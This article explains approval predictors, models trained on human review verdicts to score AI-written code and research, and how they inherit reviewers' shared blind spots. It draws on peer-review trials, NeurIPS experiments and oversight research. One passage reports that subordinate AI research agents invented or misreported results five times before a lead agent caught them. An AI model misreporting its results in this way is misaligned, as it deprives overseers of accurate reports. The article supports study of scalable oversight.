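# Predicting human approval of technical work that humans cannot evaluate

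## What an approval predictor is and what it is asked to judge

An approval predictor is a model trained to output the probability that human reviewers would approve a given piece of work. The work under review, called an *artifact*, may be a code change, a model design, an experiment plan, a proof, or a research paper. Such models are useful to companies because AI systems now produce technical work faster than people can read it, and a predictor can sort that work before reviewers see it. The standing objection is that the model predicts only the reviewers' verdict, so it may also miss flaws that they tend to miss.

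Suppose a company runs coding agents overnight, and by morning they have proposed four thousand changes to its software. Its engineers can read only two hundred. The company trains a model on years of past reviews, each showing a change and whether a colleague accepted it, and uses the model to score how likely each new change is to be accepted. A cautious company might have its engineers read the two hundred highest-scoring changes and discard the rest. A bolder one might add the highest-scoring changes to the product without review and have its engineers review the doubtful ones.

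The volumes are realistic. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000 of them, at a pace that has reached 25,000 a day. The imagined company's model estimates what a colleague would say, whereas RADAR's central score estimates how likely a change is to cause a failure in the live service. This difference matters because Meta can count those failures afterwards.

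### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler set out the general idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report published by the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2019. He wanted advanced AI systems to have some grasp of what people accept and what they object to, without anyone having to write down all the rules. He thought machine learning could extract this from news, history, fiction, advice columns, court records and moral philosophy, which all show people doing things and other people reacting. He also suggested having participants try to "fool the AI" with difficult invented cases, and using its wrong predictions about approval for further training.

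Drexler describes using the resulting model to augment direct human oversight. It would supply defaults and constraints for plans whose details nobody had specified. In engineering design, the application closest to technical review, it would help designers avoid overlooking important considerations, include the standard features people expect, and drop options whose side effects people would predictably reject.

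The approval model would work alongside human advice and AI criticism. Drexler expected an imperfect model to predict whether people would be *concerned* by something more reliably than whether they would finally approve of it. When the model predicts concern but cannot confidently predict approval, the system should ask a person, and it can learn from the answer. AI systems of comparable ability would also search plans and actions for problems and raise a warning or intervene. Drexler thought the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He also warned that systems which give people what they think they want can still lead to bad outcomes.

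The overnight pipeline uses one component of this arrangement for a harder task. Drexler's model supplies a starting estimate that a person or a critic can overrule. In the bolder version of the pipeline, the same estimate determines which changes are accepted, and nobody is in a position to overrule it on the changes that go through unread.

Drexler cites a precursor of the idea, the approval-directed agent that Paul Christiano described in 2014. This agent takes whichever action it predicts its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. It acts only on options that look good to both itself and the overseer, so the weaker of the two judgements limits how good its decisions can be.

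### From verdicts to decisions

An approval predictor is trained on records that each pair an artifact $x$ with a verdict $y$, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, built such a predictor from AIDev, a collection of pull requests by people and by AI agents. (A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers either merge or close.) Their $y$ is whether the maintainers merged the request. Their $x$ includes only the length of the title and description, the project's popularity, the hour and day of submission, the number of lines and files touched, and a few similar signals, so the model has no access to what the code does. A language model could instead read the whole change and be trained on the same objective.

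Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until its predicted probabilities $p_\theta(x)$ fit the recorded verdicts. The usual measure of misfit is the log loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \log p_\theta(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Log loss penalizes a confident wrong prediction more than a hedged one. If nine in ten reviewers would approve a change, predicting 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 and 0.47 for predicting 0.99. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts the actual frequency of approval. The loss does not depend on whether the reviewers were right.

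Some verdicts come as comparisons. A reviewer who cannot say whether a design is good may still be able to say which of two designs is better. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback (the technique that tunes chatbots on people's choices between answers), describes preferences as what one reaches for when there is no right answer. With comparisons the model gives each artifact a score $s_\theta(x)$, and training minimises

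$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_j^{+}) - s_\theta(x_j^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x_j^{+}$ is the artifact that the reviewer preferred in pair $j$ and $x_j^{-}$ the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns a lead in score into a probability: a lead of 2 means that the model expects reviewers to prefer that artifact 88% of the time. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Scores of this kind therefore rank artifacts without fixing any level at which an artifact is good enough, and a pipeline that relies on them needs an outside anchor, such as some changes that reviewers have accepted or rejected outright, before it can turn away a whole bad batch.

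A rule then converts scores into decisions. The company can pass every change with a predicted approval above a fixed threshold, say 0.95, or it can rank the batch and pass the top slice. A fixed threshold keeps the predicted quality of passed changes steady, but the number passed varies. Passing a slice of each day's batch avoids that variation but lets worse changes through in a bad week. Meta's cut-offs are percentiles of predicted risk, and Adams and colleagues report that they differ by source. By default, a change written by a person qualifies for automated handling only if it is in the lowest-risk 5%, while AI-generated changes from preset tasks with a clean record qualify in the lowest-risk 50%.

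A predictor's headline score can mislead. The best model of Pansuriya and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.958, a measure that combines the share of its predicted merges that were real with the share of real merges it caught. Predicting "merged" every time gives 0.957, because maintainers merged 91.8% of the requests. The published figures imply that, out of 1,000 requests, the model would reject about five and pass about 79 of the 82 that maintainers closed. It is somewhat better at ranking requests. Given one merged and one closed request at random, it scores the merged one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The lengths of the description and the title were among its strongest signals, ahead of most measures of the size of the change. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend such models as advisory tools for triage, which seems about right for a predictor that cannot read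 code.

### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

Three functions of an artifact $x$ are easy to confuse. Correctness, $c(x)$, is 1 if the artifact is sound and 0 if it is flawed. Human approval, $h(x)$, is the probability that a reviewer from the relevant pool would accept it. Predicted approval, $p(x)$, is the model's estimate of $h(x)$.

Anyone with a set of reviews can measure the gap between $p$ and $h$ by holding some verdicts back, running the model, and counting its wrong predictions. The same reviews cannot be used to measure the gap between $h$ and $c$, because the verdicts themselves may be wrong. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike treats the supervision of capable systems as a yes-or-no classification problem in which the truth exists but the supervisor usually has no access to it and has to build proxies.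 Human approval is one such proxy, and predicted approval is a proxy for human approval.

Even a careful reviewer's approval depends on more than correctness. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) reports that visible human effort, the behaviour of newcomers and a sense of fairness all shape whether reviewers respond to an AI-written change with mentoring, constructive feedback, audit-like scrutiny or rejection. A correct change can be rejected because it shows no sign of human effort. The recorded label may also not reflect human approval, since a change merged without human judgement is still labelled 1 in the training data. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place. They used data from AIDev, which is also the source of Pansuriya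 and colleagues' labels.

Adding reviewers makes a majority vote less likely to accept a flawed artifact when the reviewers' errors are random, but more likely to accept it when their errors are shared. A *random error* is a mistake that other reviewers, or the same reviewer on another day, would often not make. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of accepting a certain flawed change, a majority vote of five accepts it 16% of the time and a vote of fifteen only 5%. A *shared error* is a mistake that most reviewers make on the same artifact. If each reviewer's chance of accepting the change is 80% instead, a vote of five accepts it 94% of the time and a vote of fifteen more than 99%.

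A *blind spot* is a kind of flaw that reviewers object to no more often than they object to sound work. This is stricter than shared error. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of sound changes and 80% of changes with a particular flaw. They miss the flaw most of the time, but a model with enough data might still learn that the flaw makes approval less likely. If they accept 95% of both, their verdicts contain no difference for the model to learn from. How often real reviewers miss flaws, and how much of their error a predictor inherits, are empirical questions.

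### Belief and value in a verdict

Drexler cautioned that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event, a distinction that bears on the gap between $h$ and $c$. A model may reliably predict that people object to software that charges customers twice, yet fail to predict that a particular change will cause double charges. Drexler wrote that approval models may therefore fail to reflect unintended consequences that nobody could predict, but that they remain effective at judging the consequences a plan openly aims at, even when the plan is perverse.

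Applying this to technical work is an inference that goes beyond what the caveat claims. A reviewer's verdict combines a belief about what the artifact will do with a judgement of whether that is wanted. In much technical work the judgement is easy, since nobody on the team wants to lose data. Reviewers of difficult work are most likely to be wrong about what the artifact will do, which is hard to predict.

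Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the split a mathematical form. In slightly simplified notation, let $\lambda(x)$ list how strongly each relevant feature is really present in the artifact, let $\epsilon(x)$ list how strongly the reviewer believes it is present, and let $R$ list how much the reviewer likes or dislikes each one. The true value and the reviewer's evaluation are then

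$$G(x)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda_\omega(x)\,R_\omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat G(x)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon_\omega(x)\,R_\omega$$

A patch that fixes a crash, worth +1, but silently corrupts stored records, worth −10, has a true value of −9. A reviewer who notices only the fix values the patch at +1 and approves it. Both values are calculated with the same $R$, so the entire error of 10 comes from the reviewer's belief about what the patch does.

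Lang and Forré give the example of a person who lacks the competence to tell whether an attempted proof is correct. They also describe an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes believed it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They propose modeling what the person believed and attributing the approval to that belief, so that the system learns that people like grasping. The framework takes the person's wishes as given. This simplifies real reviews, where two colleagues can agree on everything a change does and still disagree about whether the extra speed is worth the messier design.

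The split also suggests why Drexler's training material would only partly carry over. News, law and fiction contain plenty of evidence about what people want but almost none about whether a given patch corrupts a database, and past code reviews contain only what the reviewers noticed.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How much a mistaken belief matters depends on whether anything other than human judgement can correct it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction it adopts from Leike (2024). *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. *Fuzzy* tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such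 criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. A reviewer can misread a crisp artifact too, but a test can show whether the reviewer was wrong.

An approval predictor can work even when the criterion for success is fuzzy. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses, so their approval is a good label. Approval is a less reliable label on *hard-to-supervise* tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On these tasks $h$ departs from $c$, and adding more reviewers does not correct the error. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from physics. Researchers in the nineteenth century widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until the work of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein in 1905 forced them to give it up. A model trained on referees' verdicts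 from 1880 would not have learned to mark a paper down for assuming the aether.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith makes a related division within alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. He thinks work that aims to increase a number is the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary empirical science is harder, though he thinks people have a good record of judging it. Conceptual research worries him most, because people check it mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak check.

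A single artifact can mix all of these. In the overnight batch, a change that must pass an existing test suite is crisp to the extent that the tests cover it. Whether a new module suits the project's direction is fuzzy, but senior engineers can usually tell. Whether a new evaluation really measures a model's honesty may be hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues note that even tasks that look crisp contain judgement calls of this sort: automated red teaming, in which an AI system probes a model for bad behaviour, requires choosing which behaviours to look for, how to construct the environment and how to interpret what happens in it.

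The difficulty also depends on who is reviewing. For future experiments, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that a specialist can supervise easily but a non-specialist cannot, because the specialist's answer can serve as the ground truth. Code review has many such cases. The engineer who wrote a subsystem may immediately see what is wrong with a change to it, but the verdict in the training data may have come from a colleague who had never opened the file.

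## What human reviewers catch and miss

To measure how often reviewers miss flaws, researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and sent the manuscripts out for review. Past reviews can't be used for this because no one has a full list of the flaws there were to find. In three well-known trials, all at medical journals, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the main planted errors.

### Planted errors

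In a trial published in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight areas of weakness, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey of the subject, notes that no reviewer found more than five.

The trial tested whether reviewers do better when a journal hides the authors' names or requires signed reports. Neither measure made a detectable difference to the number of weaknesses they noticed, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. Hiding the names did seem to affect the verdicts. Reviewers who did not know who had written the paper had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0). This matters for an approval predictor because it suggests that verdicts can change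 even when reviewers notice about as many weaknesses.

*Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues, 1998) gave 203 reviewers a fictitious manuscript with ten major and thirteen minor errors. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

The largest of the trials, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), enrolled 607 BMJ reviewers and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on peer review and predatory publishing, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. They found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors on the three papers respectively, or 29% to 33%. Between papers, some reviewers had face-to-face training, some had a self-taught package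 and some had neither, but training had only small effects. A Cochrane review of ten studies similarly concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

The error reviewers spotted most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial allocates patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. A reviewer's verdict was therefore some evidence of whether they had seen the problem. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

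These trials count the errors that reviewers found but provide little evidence about how often reviewers object to sound work. They also lack a group that reviewed the unaltered papers, so they cannot establish a blind spot. An experimenter would need to send the flawed version to some reviewers and the sound version to others, then check whether the two were accepted equally often.

Low detection rates do less damage when someone follows up each objection. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, and rejects the paper if they notice it. At least one will notice it 66% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 22% of the time. An editor who investigates every serious objection would catch about three times as many such flaws as one who counts votes from the same reviews. A training label that records only the majority verdict loses this advantage.

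### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice had two separate committees judge the same submissions. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43 (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

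*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the larger 2021 experiment, the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

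Much of this disagreement is over borderline papers rather than missed flaws. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the disputed papers. Members called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, after concluding that each had a fatal flaw. In two other cases the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal.

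Cortes and Lawrence use a simple model to separate what reviewers share from what is peculiar to each of them. The score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ is

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

where $f_i$ is the part of the score common to all reviewers of the paper, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general leniency or severity, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The fitted variances are 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once leniency is removed, about half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share.

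Cortes and Lawrence call $f_i$ the paper's objective quality, but in their model it is only whatever the reviewers' scores have in common. If all the reviewers overlook the same error, $f_i$ rises as it would for a better paper. Averaging more scores does not correct this, because it reduces only the influence of $\epsilon_{i,j}$. Cortes and Lawrence make the general point that two committees would be consistent without being correct if they both chose papers by the number of references.

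Agreement was weakest at the top of the scale. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. These choices also depended on whether a paper would interest a broad audience, so they are a poor test of correctness. Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations, but they did find one among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, which is very different from soundness, but the pattern suggests that human verdicts are a safer basis for discarding the worst work in a batch than for choosing the best.

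### Security flaws in code

There is much less controlled evidence on code review. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A company that rewarded reviewers for finding more problems might therefore also get more false alarms.

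Reviewers can also miss a flaw for decades. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. Both projects are open source, so anyone can read their code.

The old flaws that a model found in public code show that a serious problem can survive years of public scrutiny by skilled people. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many people read the relevant lines carefully, and a list of these flaws leaves out those that human reviewers caught in the first week. They are a concern for an approval predictor because, until the flaws were found, its training data would have included the code as an example of work that reviewers accept.

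### AI research graded by the people who knew the question

Reviewers of AI-generated research may know less about the question than the system that worked on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, using reviewers who already knew the question well. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

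The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. They completed the engineering with little help, reviewing literature, debugging machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to small or hand-picked datasets, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and prose so dense that it hid what the agents had done. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Another run on that question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

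The graders had spent months on the same questions, so they were far better informed than ordinary reviewers. They also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues did not give the papers to comparable experts who hadn't worked on the questions, so exactly how much the graders' earlier work helped them is unknown.

Some indirect evidence comes from reviews that the agents received during the runs from another AI agent. This reviewer saw only the finished document and the conference's review form, not the original authors' findings, yet it raised many of the same objections as they did, including the hand-picked examples and the overgeneralised negative result. It graded the work more leniently, mostly as a "Weak Reject", and listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones. This suggests that the authors' inside knowledge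 helped them more in judging how serious the faults were than in noticing them. Two papers are too few to settle the matter, and a reviewer could have rejected both without any expertise because they exceeded the conference's page limit.

The experiment also provides little evidence about false approval, the acceptance of flawed work. Neither paper was good, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers were recognising quality or rejecting everything, and the same limitation applies to the human graders. Most of the weaknesses were also visible in the papers themselves. Kirgis and colleagues checked the agents' logs and code and found no significant attempt to misrepresent results to make a paper look stronger. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught each case before the final draft. If it had missed one, a reviewer who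 read only the paper might have had no way to tell.

### Three ceilings on human judgement

The phrase "what human reviewers can detect" covers at least three levels of performance: that of a hurried reviewer, the best available expert, and experts with as much time as they want.

Most existing labels come from hurried reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that reviewers in the BMJ training trial spent an average of about 117 minutes per paper with training and 109 without. These reviewers found less than a third of the major errors. Reviewers for the NeurIPS 2021 conference could rate themselves "fairly confident" in an assessment by choosing an option which stated that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. A code reviewer who approves a change between two meetings probably doesn't check the details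 carefully either.

Choosing better reviewers considerably increases the number of flaws that review can catch. A 1998 study by Callaham and colleagues compared editors' ratings of 124 reviewers with the number of flaws each reported in a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. But even the best reviewers in the trial by Godlee and colleagues found only five of eight weaknesses.

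It is harder to identify the better reviewers from verdicts alone. Callaham and colleagues also looked at how often each reviewer recommended acceptance and how often the recommendation matched the editor's decision. Both were poor guides to the ability to find flaws. This suggests that if a company gives more weight to engineers whose reviews usually match the final outcome, it could favour people who are good at anticipating the decision over people who are good at finding problems. Having senior engineers rate the reviews would take more work than computing weights from the record, but would probably produce better weights.

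Nobody has measured the third ceiling directly. The authors who graded the agents' papers come closest, because they had already done months of relevant work. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes experts days, which is feasible for two papers but not for four thousand overnight code changes. The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are weaker evidence about this ceiling than they may seem. A file can be public for 27 years without any expert spending a week on the faulty part, and more careful study might have exposed the flaws much sooner.

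Reviewers would miss some errors no matter how long they spent reading. Referees in 1880 could not have found the mistake about the aether by reading more carefully, because no one had yet made the measurement that cast doubt on it. Extra time helps much more when the work itself contains evidence of the error than when that evidence has to come from outside.

### Is checking easier than producing?

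The hope that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves rests partly on the idea that judging work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike argued in 2022 that evaluation is generally easier than generation. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued the same year that verification is not easier than generation in general.

Checking work can be easier or harder than producing it. Building a school timetable without clashes can take days, while checking one takes minutes. But anyone can write a program that is certain to finish running, whereas Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. Checking is harder in this case because a programmer can choose a simple design and know why it works, while a checker has to deal with any design they are given.

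A reviewer can prove that code contains a bug by finding one input on which it fails, but proving that the code has no bugs means accounting for every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. That is too many to test one by one, so the reviewer has to reason about the code. More generally, a reviewer can reject work because of one good objection, whereas approving it implies that no serious objection exists.

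Leike's claim therefore holds best for work that can be checked directly, such as a proof in a formal language, which a machine can verify step by step, or a change meant to make a program faster, which anyone can time. It holds less well for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, since the NeurIPS committees missed incorrect ones. Wentworth's claim fits security review, where the reviewer must rule out every possible attack, and large changes to unfamiliar code, which can be harder to understand than to write. The producer can make review easier by writing simpler code or by supplying an argument for its safety that the reviewer can follow.

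Empirical research lies between these cases. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers identified serious weaknesses that the agents never managed to fix, which they see as a gap between producing and checking. This supports Leike on rejecting weak papers. Accepting a paper is harder, because the reviewer has to trust that the experiments took place as described and that the authors did not leave out a result that would change the conclusion.

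Carlsmith considers an argument that would extend the optimistic view even to difficult research. Researchers evaluate their own work as they go, so anyone who believes that people could eventually solve a problem without AI must also believe that they could recognise a solution. Carlsmith replies that this shows only that people can evaluate work produced by people. A reviewer usually has good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest research, which makes up for some of what the reviewer cannot check in the paper. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so the reviewer would have to find more of the problems by reading.

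The optimistic view has the least support in conceptual research. Carlsmith observes that researchers still disagree about which existing alignment work is any good, and humans produced all of that work. A reviewer who cannot run an experiment or check a formal proof has to repeat much of the author's reasoning, and may repeat the author's mistake.

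## When a model that imitates reviewers inherits their errors

An approval predictor trained with log loss on enough data accurately reproduces its reviewers' judgments, including the mistakes that most of them make. It can still catch more errors in the work than a typical reviewer does, because a company can use predicted probabilities more carefully than it can use a handful of votes. A capable model may also contain information that the reviewers lack, although training on their verdicts does little to bring that information out.

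### What the log loss rewards

Take an artifact that a reviewer from the relevant pool would approve with probability $h$. If the model predicts $p$, its expected loss on one verdict, and the slope of that loss, are

$$\ell(p) = -h\log p-(1-h)\log(1-p), \qquad \ell'(p)=\frac{p-h}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $h$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $p=h$. Correctness does not appear in the formula, so it affects the prediction only through its effect on what reviewers do.

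Suppose 80% of reviewers would approve a change that silently corrupts stored records. A model that predicts 0.80 has an average loss of 0.50. A model that detects the corruption and predicts 0.05 has an average loss of 2.41, so further training would push its prediction up towards 0.80.

If anything, more data makes this worse. After ten verdicts on changes of this kind, the model might have seen six approvals or ten, so its estimate of the approval rate could be far too low or too high. After ten thousand, its estimate will be very close to 80%, the rate at which reviewers mistakenly approve such changes. Similarly, when the model is trained on comparisons, the best-fitting scores reproduce how often reviewers prefer one artifact to another, as closely as one score per artifact allows.

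The argument assumes that the model's input includes everything that affects the verdict. A model with less information predicts the average approval rate among artifacts with the same input. Pansuriya and colleagues' model, whose input does not include the code, must give the same score to a sound change and a disastrous one if their descriptions, sizes and other recorded signals match.

The argument also applies only to the kinds of artifact in the training data. If a new coding agent writes changes unlike any the reviewers have seen, their verdicts on older work do not determine what the model will predict. The model might extrapolate the reviewers' habits correctly, or it might copy neither their judgement nor their mistakes.

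### Five reviewers and three flaws

The way a company uses the verdicts matters a lot, as an example with invented figures shows. Five reviewers examine each change independently. Each has a 60% chance of noticing a missing error check and a 20% chance of noticing a timing bug, which causes trouble only when two processes run at once. Each also wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes. None of them notices privacy leaks, so each objects to a change containing one at the same 5% rate.

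| | Missing error check | Timing bug | Privacy leak | Sound change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 60% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| A majority of the five objects | 68% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| At least one of the five objects | 99% | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| Approval predicted by an ideal model | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A majority vote finds missing error checks more often than a single reviewer does, but it finds timing bugs less often, because most reviewers miss them. If the company instead acts on any single objection, it catches 67% of the timing bugs but sends back 23% of the sound changes. In a batch of 4,000 changes with 80 timing bugs and no other flaws, it catches about 54 of the bugs and sends back about 887 sound changes.

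An ideal approval predictor can do better than either rule. If the company passes every change with a predicted approval above 0.5, it catches all the missing error checks and none of the timing bugs. If it raises the cut-off to 0.9, it catches both kinds of flaw and passes all the sound work. The predictor outperforms the five reviewers here because it was trained on many more than five verdicts, which lets it distinguish an approval rate of 80% from the usual, higher rate.

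In practice, some sound changes are ugly, badly explained or controversial, and may have an approval rate of 80% rather than 95% even though they work. A cut-off of 0.9 would reject these along with the timing bugs, and the company could not tell which was which from the score alone. The model also has to estimate the rates. With 20 verdicts on each kind of change, the difference between 80% and 95% is only about one and a half times its standard error, compared with more than three times with 100 verdicts on each.

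The form of the label also matters. If the company records only each panel's majority verdict, it labels 94% of changes with timing bugs "approved", compared with 99.9% of sound changes. A model could still detect this difference, but it would need about nine times as many reviewed changes to do so with the same confidence as from the five separate verdicts.

None of these choices helps with the privacy leak, because a cut-off strict enough to reject the leaks also rejects the sound changes. How well an approval predictor can catch flaws that reviewers sometimes notice depends on how the company uses its predictions, but no use of them can overcome reviewers' blind spots.

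### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Real reviewers differ in skill, unlike the five in the example. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody has the true answers. They developed the method for patient records, which contain many measurement errors. The method can start by treating the majority answer as the truth and counting how often each observer disagrees with it. It then revises its estimate of the truth, giving more weight to the observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

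Reviewers can deserve very different weights. Suppose that they err independently and that half of all changes are flawed. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time should then outweigh five who disagree with her and are each right 60% of the time.

The usual form of the method assumes that observers' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, and shared errors violate this assumption. If four of five engineers nearly always miss timing bugs and the fifth nearly always finds them, the method may classify the changes as sound and the fifth engineer's reports as false alarms. It would then give less weight to the only engineer who could find the bugs. The journal trials suggest a similar risk, since a reviewer's record of agreeing with the editor was a poor guide to their ability to find flaws.

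Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated averaging with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, without including the rules or the players' ratings. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 played at a level of around 1500, above that of anyone in their training data.

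The improvement depended on how the researchers chose moves from the model. A model trained to predict moves under a log loss learns the average of the players' habits, including their blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a model that plays each move as often as it predicts that move can never beat the best of the players. They therefore lowered the *temperature*, which controls how often the model plays something other than its top prediction. Near zero, it almost always plays the top prediction. This works like a majority vote. If weak players make different blunders but often find the same good move, the model plays the good move.

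Most of the benefit came from relatively few positions. Near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player can play reasonably for much of a game and then lose it with one serious mistake.

Accepting only changes with a predicted approval above 0.5 has the same effect as sampling at a very low temperature. Each reviewer catches only 60% of missing error checks, but the ideal predictor catches all of them because it gives those changes a predicted approval of 0.4, which is below the threshold.

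The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They also found less variety in the stronger players' moves. If expert reviewers are similar, making few careless mistakes but sharing more misconceptions, averaging will improve their judgements less than it improves novices' judgements.

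Zhang and colleagues also prove that an imitator can surpass a group of specialists, each of whom is reliable in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, because the random guesses cancel out and the specialist's answer becomes the most common. Code reviewers are unlikely to guess at random outside their own area, since someone who sees nothing wrong with an unfamiliar database change will usually approve it. Suppose one reviewer in five is a database specialist who always rejects changes with a certain flaw. If the other four choose at random, the approval rate for those changes is 40%, and a cut-off of 50% rejects them. If the other four approve 95% of the time, the rate is 76%, and only a cut-off above that rejects them.

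Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, treat this removal of errors as one of three ways a model can outperform its data sources. They call the others skill selection and skill generalization, and use simulated experts with different areas of knowledge to study which kinds of variety in the data help. Zhang and colleagues say the chess result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Correcting a mistake shared by all reviewers might require such solutions.

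### Two functions that fit the same labels

A language model may have information about a mistake that reviewers share, because it learned from manuals, textbooks and bug reports before it was trained on a company's reviews. It might therefore be able to detect that a patch corrupts a database even though most of the company's engineers would approve the patch. Getting the model to report the problem is difficult when its training examples come from those same engineers.

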